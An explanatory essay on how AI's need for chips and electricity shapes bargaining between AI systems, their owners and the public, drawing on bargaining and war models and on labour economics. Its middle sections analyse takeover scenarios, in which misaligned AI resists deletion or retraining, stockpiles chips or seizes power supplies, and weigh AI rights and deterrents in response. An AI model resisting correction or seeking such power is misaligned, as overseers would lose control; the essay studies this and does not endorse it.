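# The computing and energy demands of AI, and the bargaining leverage they create between AI and society

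## What AI systems run on and what bargaining leverage means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, and the companies that develop them depend on others for most of both. Other firms manufacture the chips, utilities connect the power, and governments decide who may build, sell and export. A supplier has bargaining leverage because it can ask for something in return for what it provides, or refuse to provide it. Writers on AI debate how much this leverage is worth, and to whom, partly because of what suppliers can charge today and partly because AI systems may later do most of an economy's work or act on their own goals.

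### From a request back to the mine

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question goes to a model, which is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) with a procedure for multiplying and adding them. AI chips, which are processors built for AI models, do this arithmetic. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which can perform trillions of calculations per second, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI. Computing power used for AI is called compute.

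The political scientist Van de Graaf (2025) points out in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of them. A supply step controlled by so few parties is a chokepoint, meaning that buyers cannot avoid it. The chips also need fast memory beside them to hold the model's parameters. In 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that a shortage of this "high-bandwidth" memory had developed within six months and expected it to last at least through the end of 2027.

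Chips and memory sit in racks about the size of a large refrigerator, and a data centre is a group of buildings full of these racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard rack holds 72 Nvidia GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about a tenth of that. AI racks produce too much heat for air alone to remove, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the equipment. Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre powers the chips, and cooling uses much of the rest.

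Transformers outside the building reduce the high voltage used for long-distance transmission to a level the site can use. (These are electrical equipment, unrelated to the neural-network design of the same name.) An industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes finished data halls that sit idle for months because such equipment has not arrived. The site also needs a grid connection, which includes the lines, the substation, and the utility's agreement to deliver a stated amount of power through them.

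The grid connection carries electricity from power plants. Some developers build their own plants, usually gas-fired, beside the data centre, which is called onsite generation. Many use both sources. The plan for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, was to start on onsite gas and connect to the grid later.

AI's supply chain goes back to mines and refineries. Chips need silicon and gallium, and electrical equipment needs copper. A very large data centre campus can contain nearly as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year, Van de Graaf writes, and China controls 80 to 90 per cent of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, argue that the main constraints are power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity, and that the chips themselves are a smaller one. The parts of this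 supply chain are scarce for different reasons. Very few firms can make a leading AI chip. More can build a gas plant or a transformer, and buyers of those mostly have to contend with long waits.

### Training, inference and the units

Training is the computation that produces a model. Computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters using a large body of data or feedback. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

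According to Ostrovsky, training a leading model recently took around 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a chatbot's reply takes roughly 10^14. If everyone on Earth did one of these operations every second, the training run would take about 400 million years. A model would have to produce roughly a trillion replies before inference used as much compute as its final training run. This comparison leaves out experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, which together use many times as much of a company's compute as the final run. It also leaves out AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software and use far more compute per request than a chatbot does.

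Control over training compute gives different leverage from control over inference compute. Cutting off training compute delays the next model but leaves current models running, while cutting off inference compute stops the models already in use.

People often confuse two units used to measure electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures the rate of use at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours and measures the amount used over time. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A constant draw of 1 GW over the 8,760 hours of a year adds up to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, so its average draw is close to 1 GW. The world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh in 2025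 by the IEA's count, an average of about 55 GW.

A grid can have plenty of terawatt-hours over a year and still be short of gigawatts on a hot afternoon, and utilities have to plan for the hour when supply is tightest. According to Ostrovsky, if data centres cut their annual electricity use by only 0.25 per cent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity.

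### Who is bargaining with whom

The phrase "AI and society" covers at least three distinct parties. The first is the AI systems themselves, insofar as they act, or may come to act, on goals of their own. The second is the firms that own them, which today sign the contracts for chips and power. The third is the public, which deals with AI as customers, workers and neighbours of data centres, and through governments.

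These parties have different interests, and so do members of the public. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power Colossus 1, the data centre that trained its Grok 4 model. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Customers elsewhere could use the model without being exposed to this pollution. An AI firm's leverage also depends on whom it is bargaining with. A chip shortage weakens the firm's position with its chip supplier but may strengthen its position with customers who want what its chips can do.

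The sociology paper *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that "X has power" means nothing until one adds over whom, because X may dominate Y while giving way to Z. An argument about leverage between AI and society therefore has to name the two parties that are bargaining, because what holds for one pair may not hold for another. A county may be able to get good terms from a data-centre developer, but that does not show that humanity could get them from an AI system that no longer took instructions from its owner.

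### Fallbacks and the price of dependence

A party's fallback, called the disagreement point in bargaining theory, is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. Leverage is the ability to make another party worse off by withholding something it needs or harming it directly.

The standard account of how the two connect comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people. His idealised bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about what the other wants. He measured each side's gain from its fallback, which counts as zero, and set three conditions on the result. The two should not settle on a deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a certain deal from a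 wide range of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options disappear. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to pick the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If the parties can settle up in money, and each values an extra dollar about the same throughout the range at stake, this means they choose the arrangement that creates the largest total gain and split that gain equally.

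In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, a developer wants a grid connection for a data centre. The connection is worth 100 to the developer, whose fallback is to use its own gas plant, which would leave it with 60. Serving the site costs the utility 10, and without a deal the utility gets nothing. A deal creates 100 − 10 = 90 in total, compared with 60 without one, so the gain is 30. Each side takes 15 of that gain, so the developer pays 25 and is left with 75, while the utility makes 15 above its cost. This price maximises the product of the two gains, at 15 × 15 = 225. At a price of 20, the developer would gain 20 and the utility 10, for a product of 200.

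If gas turbines are hard to get and the developer's fallback is worth only 20, the gain from a deal rises to 70, each side takes 35, and the price rises to 45. The same connection costs the utility no more to provide, but the developer pays 20 more because its fallback is worse. The price in this example is (110 − fallback) / 2, so every drop of 1 in the fallback raises the price by 0.5.

Developers have reason to worry about relying on onsite power as their fallback. The IEA calculates that reliable onsite gas power requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, and turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so building onsite may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

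In Emerson's equation, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. From this he derived four ways an unequal relationship can move back towards balance. The weaker side can want the thing less, as a developer does when it builds a smaller site. It can find another source, such as a gas plant or a different county. It can give the stronger side a larger stake, for instance through tax revenue that a county comes to rely on. Or it can deny the stronger side its alternatives, which in practice means forming a coalition. Emerson's example was organised labour. If a single town turns down a data centre, the developer may go to the next town, but it loses that option if the whole region refuses together.

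The equal split is a benchmark that depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Nash did not model the haggling. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) modelled it as two sides taking turns making offers. They found that the outcome approaches Nash's as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided one picks the right disagreement point, which is not trivial. According to *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), an alternative that a party can take only by walking away should not affect the deal unless that party really would walk away. Their laboratory results favoured this prediction over the conventional one.

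That analysis changes the result of the example. Suppose that a stalemate leaves both sides with nothing and that delay hurts them equally. They then split the full 90 into 45 each, at a price of 55. A gas plant worth 20 doesn't change the price, because the developer already gets more than that from the deal. A gas plant worth 60 does, because the utility has to lower its price to 40 to keep its customer. The more dependent developer still pays more (55 rather than 40). But once the alternative is worth less to the developer than the deal, making it even worse doesn't raise the price further.

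Nash also assumed that neither side can affect the other without its consent. Leverage in the wider sense breaks that assumption, because the two sides may fight if they don't agree. Fighting is destructive, so some settlement would usually leave both sides better off, but they may still fail to reach one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) survey several reasons for this in *Causes of War*. Each side may have private information about its own strength, or a side that expects to grow stronger may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep to today's terms later. According to the AI Safety Book, a textbook, the factors that could push people and AI agents into conflict include shifts in power, uncertainty about a rival's capabilities, and prizes that the two sides cannot divide.

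A deal that beats a person's fallback may still leave that person worse off than before AI existed. If AI has halved what a translator can earn elsewhere, a job at 60 per cent of the old wage pays more than the fallback but less than the translator earned before AI.

### Four views of what the dependence does

There are four competing views of how AI's dependence on computing and energy affects bargaining, and they differ partly over who is bargaining with whom. On the first view, an AI system with its own goals would have reason to cooperate with people as long as it needed them to supply and maintain its chips and power. The second view concerns workers and the employers who could replace them with AI. If compute stays scarce, on this view, its owners will reserve it for the tasks where it earns most, which will leave people paid work in other tasks. On the third view, the need for resources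 makes AI a rival, because a system pursuing almost any goal could do more with the energy, land and materials that people are using. On the fourth view, whoever owns the compute has the leverage, and most of the public, like the AI systems themselves, will have to accept the owners' terms.

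## The view that dependence gives AI a reason to cooperate

An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep it running. The research group AI Impacts made this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts answers that the AI would probably lose as well, because people run the power plants and make replacement parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on skills that engineers pass on through apprenticeship.

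A very capable AI might learn to do all this work itself. AI Impacts accepts that, but argues that the AI could not be confident of succeeding unless it practised first, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade or coerce skilled workers, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. A commenter on the article objects that it never treats these obstacles as problems an AI would be trying to solve, and so misses partial solutions, such as stockpiling chips before acting to gain some time. The commenter agrees that such an AI would need people for a while and thinks the interesting question is how long.

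By this argument, an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to cooperate with them. A dictator also needs living workers, but can force them to work. Cooperation requires that the AI do better by dealing with people than by controlling them, and that people do better by dealing with the AI than by shutting it down.

### Why each side might attack first

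In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask when both of those conditions would hold. They consider AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's and can anticipate what people will do. These systems have what they call moderate power, meaning people could not reliably control them, but the systems could still fare badly in a fight with people.

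Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company would profit from replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its own goals after being deleted or retrained. The police and the courts would side with the company, so an AI that resists has to expect a conflict with the state as well.

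Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
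|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order rests on the assumptions that the winner gets to use what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, and striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could also describe the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

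To add AI Impacts' point to the table, suppose that winning is worth only 2,000 to the AI, because its power and chips would eventually run out. If humans were peaceful, the AI would then prefer peace, which is worth 3,000 to it. But humans would still get 5,000 by shutting it down, so they would still attack, and the AI would still do better to attack than to wait, as long as fighting back leaves it with more than nothing. In this game, then, the AI's dependence on people leads to peace only if people also lose something by destroying the AI.

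Salib and Goldstein also point out that the people who decide whether to attack a misaligned AI would bear only a small part of the risk. Treating humanity as one player hides this problem. When a company shuts down the AI, the company gets the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expected to help the company.

### Why a promise is not enough

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down and has little more to lose. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because if either side attacked and won, no court would remain to hear the case and the losing side might not survive to bring it.

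People could also give AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained. Salib and Goldstein show that this works only for some payoffs. The AI would do better to fight unless it got more than 1,000 from obeying its owner, and humans would do better to leave the AI alone unless they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when humans have 5,000 to divide, and Salib and Goldstein's example gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. If humans had only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The right would also be hard to trust, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of humanity's share, so the more generous it is, the more people would gain by taking it back.

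### How trade could change the incentives

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their main example is a trade for compute, which an AI needs for almost anything it might want to do. Humans own all the computers, so an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Today its owner could forbid the deal, or allow it and then take the computing time.

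A single trade like this is small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each side gets 3 from a trade that both carry out and 1 if neither does. Without enforceable contracts, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the other side with nothing, so neither side risks trading. If a court can award damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by carrying out the trade.

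A successful attack yields a payoff of 5,000 but can happen only once, while each trade yields 3 to each side and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000. This gives people a reason to keep the AI running and the AI a reason to leave people alone.

That total assumes that each side values a trade years from now as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, an endless series has a finite value of 3 divided by the discount. At a discount of 0.1 per cent per trade, that is 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent. An AI that traded once a day would have to value a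 trade a year from now at more than about 80 per cent of one today, and an AI that traded once a week at more than about 97 per cent. A constant risk that trade will stop has the same effect as a discount. These figures come from an illustrative model, but an AI will have much more reason to keep the peace if it is patient and trades often.

Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 if it also attacks and nothing if it trades. If V is the total value of continued trade to each side, the payoffs imply that a side should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will also trade is greater than 1,000 / (V − 4,000). That chance has to be above 50 per cent if V is 6,000, and above one in six if V is 10,000. If V is barely more than 5,000, each side has to be almost certain that the other will trade. Salib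 and Goldstein think the law could help even if it did not change anyone's payoffs, because granting AI systems rights would show them that people intended to trade. They favour granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would then be giving up control that they could easily have kept, which would make the signal more believable.

Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial by Jha and Shayo (2019), Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review they cite, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This evidence is moderately good for trade among people, but how far it applies to AI systems depends on whether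 they respond to incentives in similar ways.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

The argument fails for an AI that could defeat humanity while losing little and had nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein call such systems high-power and say that, if the first candidates for rights are of this kind, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely capable to reach this point. It would need weapons that left the world's resources intact and killed people too quickly for them to destroy those resources themselves.

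An AI could also lose its reason to trade without being so powerful. If it were mainly short of energy, which people need to live, it might do better to take the world's power supply than to pay workers who use some of it. If it were mainly short of chips, people would not be competing with it for them, and it could still gain by hiring people for work that would otherwise use up compute. On this view, dependence on chips is better for people than dependence on electricity.

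The rights might make an AI more dangerous, because it could use its earnings to buy compute and become powerful enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These would forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to spend money on weapons or political influence, and regulators could make it keep records of how it used its compute. Once it had property and income, fines could deter it from breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might harm an AI a great deal and people fairly little, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. The threat would make an attack less attractive even if it had only some chance of working.

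### Why the two sides might still fight

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is less optimistic than the article he wrote with Salib. He uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war. Two sides want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. War is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. These add up to 1 − d, which leaves room for a settlement that both prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

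This holds only if they agree about p. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the pot and each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot from war and will refuse anything less, but together they are asking for 1.12 of the pot. With a fifth lost to war, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

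Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree in this way. Test scores don't translate into the odds of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Some human weapons, such as biological ones, may have no effect on software. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and many people might not take AI seriously as an opponent. Dependence on physical supplies could make estimates a little more accurate, because people can count chips and power stations. But they would learn mainly how much computing power an AI had, and much less about what the AI could do with it.

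His other main worry is that AI systems are likely to grow stronger, which would make it hard for them to commit to today's terms. An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose humanity and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. A war this year would settle who gets both pots and destroy a fifth of each. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 90 per cent chance next year. If humanity fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole pot this year and 0.28 next year, because the AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting. That makes 1.28, so humanity does better to fight now even if the AI offers it everything this year.

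If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 30 to 80 per cent, humanity could get up to 1.36 by waiting and would get 1.12 by fighting, so a peaceful deal would be possible. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that sides can often reach a deal when power shifts gradually, and he is more concerned about sudden jumps in AI's abilities.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem because it creates new wealth. In the first example, trade would avoid the problem if humanity could count on gaining more than 0.16 from it over the two years. But their main example pays the AI in compute, and more compute is one of the things Goldstein expects to make AI systems stronger. He warns that some bargains themselves change the balance of power, such as letting an AI improve itself or getting it to accept an off-switch. A large payment in compute seems to be another. Paying in something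 that gave the AI less power would be safer for people, though the AI might want it less.

Trade would also be fragile if both sides knew when it would end. Each would want to attack just before the last trade. Expecting this, each would want to attack before the second-to-last trade, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful outcome therefore requires that trade have no fixed end. If people and AI systems came to agree on a date by which AI could maintain its own chips and power, the peace might break down well before that date.

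Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited. People have limited wars with boundaries that both sides recognise, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own that people could agree to spare. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, so people could not attack the AI without harming other people.

### What people could offer

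Goldstein's proposals follow from these causes of war. Better tests of AI abilities would reduce disagreement about who would win, and a cap on how quickly those abilities grow would make promises easier to believe. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. Because democracies rarely fight each other, he proposes letting AI systems become citizens of democracies or setting up a democratic state for them. He takes the idea of published "price lists" from the physicist Leo Szilard. These would state in advance what an attacker would lose for each kind of attack. For instance, an AI that destroyed a particular city would lose a particular computing cluster.

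Property and contract rights are easier to start with than a state in Antarctica, because courts already enforce them for corporations. People would also gain directly from the trades. But these rights would take away some of what AI companies now own. A company that can use all of an AI's work has little reason to let the AI sell part of it to someone else, even if that would make everyone safer. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that the law would have to change because companies are unlikely to grant the rights on their own.

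### Whether the AI needs stable goals

AI Impacts says that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that cared only about the next hour would not be deterred by the prospect of its chips wearing out in six years. It would also have less reason to seize control of the world's resources, so dropping the assumption of long-term goals weakens both the case for fearing AI and the case for expecting it to cooperate. Some danger would remain, because some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might do something similar.

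Salib and Goldstein's argument does not require an AI to be conscious, or to want anything people would consider worthwhile. The AI only has to respond to incentives in pursuit of its goals and care about trades well into the future. At one trade a day, 1,667 trades would take more than four and a half years. AI companies routinely replace old models with new ones, and an AI that expected its owner to retrain or retire it before then would have little to gain from being patient.

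The argument still holds if an AI's goals change somewhat. Compute is useful for almost any purpose, so an AI whose goals had shifted would probably still want to trade for it. But the AI deciding today whether to keep the peace must also care about what its later self will do with the compute. If retraining could turn an AI that wanted to find prime numbers into one that wanted to write poetry, the first AI would have little reason to preserve access to compute for the second.

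## The view that scarce computing power keeps human work valuable

An AI that was short of chips, or a company that owned one, could gain by hiring people, because each job a person did would free computing power for something else. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do every task better than any person can, but uses this reasoning to argue that most people could still have well-paid work.

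### Why an employer might hire the worse worker

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than another person would. Smith borrows the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from his deals. Compute is AI's equivalent of the venture capitalist's time. The world has a limited amount of it at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none.

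In Smith's example, a given amount of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human doctor see the patient.

Suppose a unit of compute can either earn a company 100 dollars in research or do two bookkeeping jobs, while a person can do one. Each job the AI does costs the company 50 dollars of research, so the company would pay a person up to 50 dollars to do it instead. The bookkeeper can't bargain for more than that because the company can fall back on the AI, and competition between bookkeepers could push pay lower.

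Now suppose the company gets more compute and uses up its best research projects, until the best remaining use of another unit earns only 10 dollars. AI bookkeeping then costs 5 dollars a job, so the most the company will pay the bookkeeper per job falls to 5 dollars, even though she works as well as before.

Readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that abundant AI would make society richer and a richer society would want more from AI, so the cost of using it for minor tasks would rise "without limit". But comparative advantage explains who does which job, whether the job pays 5 dollars or 50. The pay depends on how much one more unit of compute is worth. Smith needs that value to stay high as the supply of compute grows, which is a separate assumption about demand. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct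 reply to Smith, objects that the model's simplifying assumptions stop holding when AI becomes very capable.

### Pay when AI can do every job

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen to pay in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. The second is that compute is limited at any given time but keeps growing without bound. He also assumes competitive markets, which pay workers and the owners of compute what each adds to output, and an economy that doubles its output when it doubles all its inputs. Wages then tend towards

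wage = A × CEU

Here A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the compute AI would need to replace the worker in the most compute-intensive task the worker can do. In the bookkeeping example, CEU is half a unit, so the wage is 50 dollars when A is 100 and 5 dollars when A is 10. Restrepo finds that when compute is the limit on automation, A falls as compute grows and settles above zero. People therefore keep a positive wage, but A doesn't rise without limit, contrary to what Smith expects.

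Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not lead AI to do only the most valuable jobs and leave the rest to people. If AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would grow with compute while the number of medical appointments stayed the same. Eventually an extra appointment would be worth so much more than extra engineering that it would make sense to move some compute into medicine. From then on, the cost of an AI appointment would limit what doctors could charge.

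This applies to what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, meaning work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. He suggests that this includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without an increase in other kinds of work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and the work of judges, and people might go on doing some of it indefinitely. They would earn less than A × CEU, because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate their jobs.

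As compute grows, wages become a tiny share of total income. If the world's machines had 99 times the compute needed to replace all human workers, labour's share of output would be at most 1 per cent. A strike by half the workforce would then reduce output by no more than half a per cent. People's work could therefore still be worth paying for, but they would gain little leverage by refusing to do it.

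Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the economy is efficient, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must already be adding at least as much where they are. His baseline is an economy with no useful compute, and some workers can still lose while others gain. Total wages can also fall during the transition if AI suddenly becomes able to do jobs when compute is already plentiful. If compute is scarce, they rise steadily, which supports part of Smith's case.

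Wages can keep growing if AI also improves technology. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI does scientific research, better technology raises the value of everything that compute and people produce. If compute and technology each grew by 10 per cent a year, wages would grow by about 10 per cent and output by about 20. Labour's share of output would still shrink towards zero, because output would grow faster than wages.

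### Why pay could fall sooner

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a similar result with a model in which chips, robots and power plants are forms of capital. Once labour is no longer scarce in the model, w = R = A, where w is the wage, R is what a unit of capital earns, and A is the productivity of the whole economy, which differs from Restrepo's A. The result assumes competitive markets and that a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour, so an employer won't pay more for one than for the other.

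Korinek and Suh's simulation starts from an economy in which workers receive about 66 per cent of income. The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4, which falls by 64 per cent to 0.5 once machines can do everything, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. The drop is compatible with Restrepo's finding about total wages, because workers in this model would also earn 0.5 with no automation. Partial automation raises wages by giving people more machines to work with, and full automation eliminates that gain.

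Wages can reach this low point before machines can do every task. The more capital there is per worker, the more tasks machines can take over before labour stops being scarce. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Wages start to fall sharply when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and they lose about 85 per cent of their value.

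The outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. If it does, and some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise for ever. In one scenario, AI rapidly takes over many jobs but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough capital to make the remaining human work scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also consider compute separately from other capital. Their result weakens Smith's argument, because scarce compute protects the people whose jobs AI is taking over but can hold back everyone else's pay. When AI first becomes able to do a group of tasks, there isn't enough compute to do them all, so the owners of compute earn very high returns. Those returns fund more chips, and wages fall until machines have replaced everyone doing those tasks. After that, more compute raises wages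 by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. The high returns on compute eventually disappear, although Korinek and Suh say this may take a long time.

### What AI work costs now

The ceiling on pay for an hour of human work is the number of chip-hours AI needs to do the same work, multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. The cost of building a data centre gives a rough minimum for that price. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and capital costs of 35 billion dollars. That is 50,000 dollars per H100, or about 1.14 dollars an hour if the equipment runs constantly for five years. Electricity, staff and financing add to this. Scarcity may also raise the rental price, since demand for chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

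If renting a chip cost 1.14 dollars an hour, a bookkeeper who charged 30 dollars an hour would be cheaper than AI only if the AI needed more than about 26 chip-hours to do an hour of her work. A higher rental price would help her, because at 3 dollars an hour the threshold would fall to 10 chip-hours.

The amount of compute a job takes has been changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. At that rate, a task that cost 130 dollars this year would cost 10 next year and less than 1 the year after. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for ordinary jobs. AI agents push costs back up because they use much more compute. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that agents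 doing coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as ordinary code reasoning and chat. If the 13-fold fall applied to agents too, it would take about 2.7 years to cancel out that increase.

Smith's argument also depends on how much work all the world's chips could do. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading AI agents at once. If the agents ran nonstop and each did as much in an hour as a person, they could do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million people on 40-hour weeks. That would leave much work for humans. But the same chips could run billions of agents using more efficient open models, so compute could be scarce only for work that needs the best models.

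That ceiling does not apply to work that AI cannot yet do well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI can still take over parts of a job without meeting that standard.

In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 per cent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent below where they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. The scenarios come from a company that sells AI, but they show that pay could stay far from collapse as long as people can still move into work that AI does not do.

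### The exception for energy and land

Smith makes an exception to his argument. People don't need compute to live, but they do need energy and land, which AI also uses. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may be willing to pay more for energy than people can afford. The bookkeeper might earn 50 dollars a day, while data centre owners would pay 60 for the land and fuel she needs each day. She would still have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but her wages wouldn't cover what she needs to live.

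Smith compares this to what happened to horses. When motor vehicles arrived, horses were still better at pulling things than at anything else, but the city land and human effort used to keep them had become more valuable for other purposes. He also gives human examples, such as a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. Growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened the famine because markets sent local resources to richer people far away.

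In 2024, Smith thought other limits might keep AI from taking the energy people need. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that energy is not the main obstacle to making more compute. While that holds, buying up people's energy won't produce much more AI. He also expected most governments to step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay two years later, he put more weight on the risk and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

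The formal models support his concern. Restrepo's argument that workers as a group cannot lose fails if output also depends on another limited resource, because people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for that resource. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would benefit workers who owned land but might leave those who rented it worse off.

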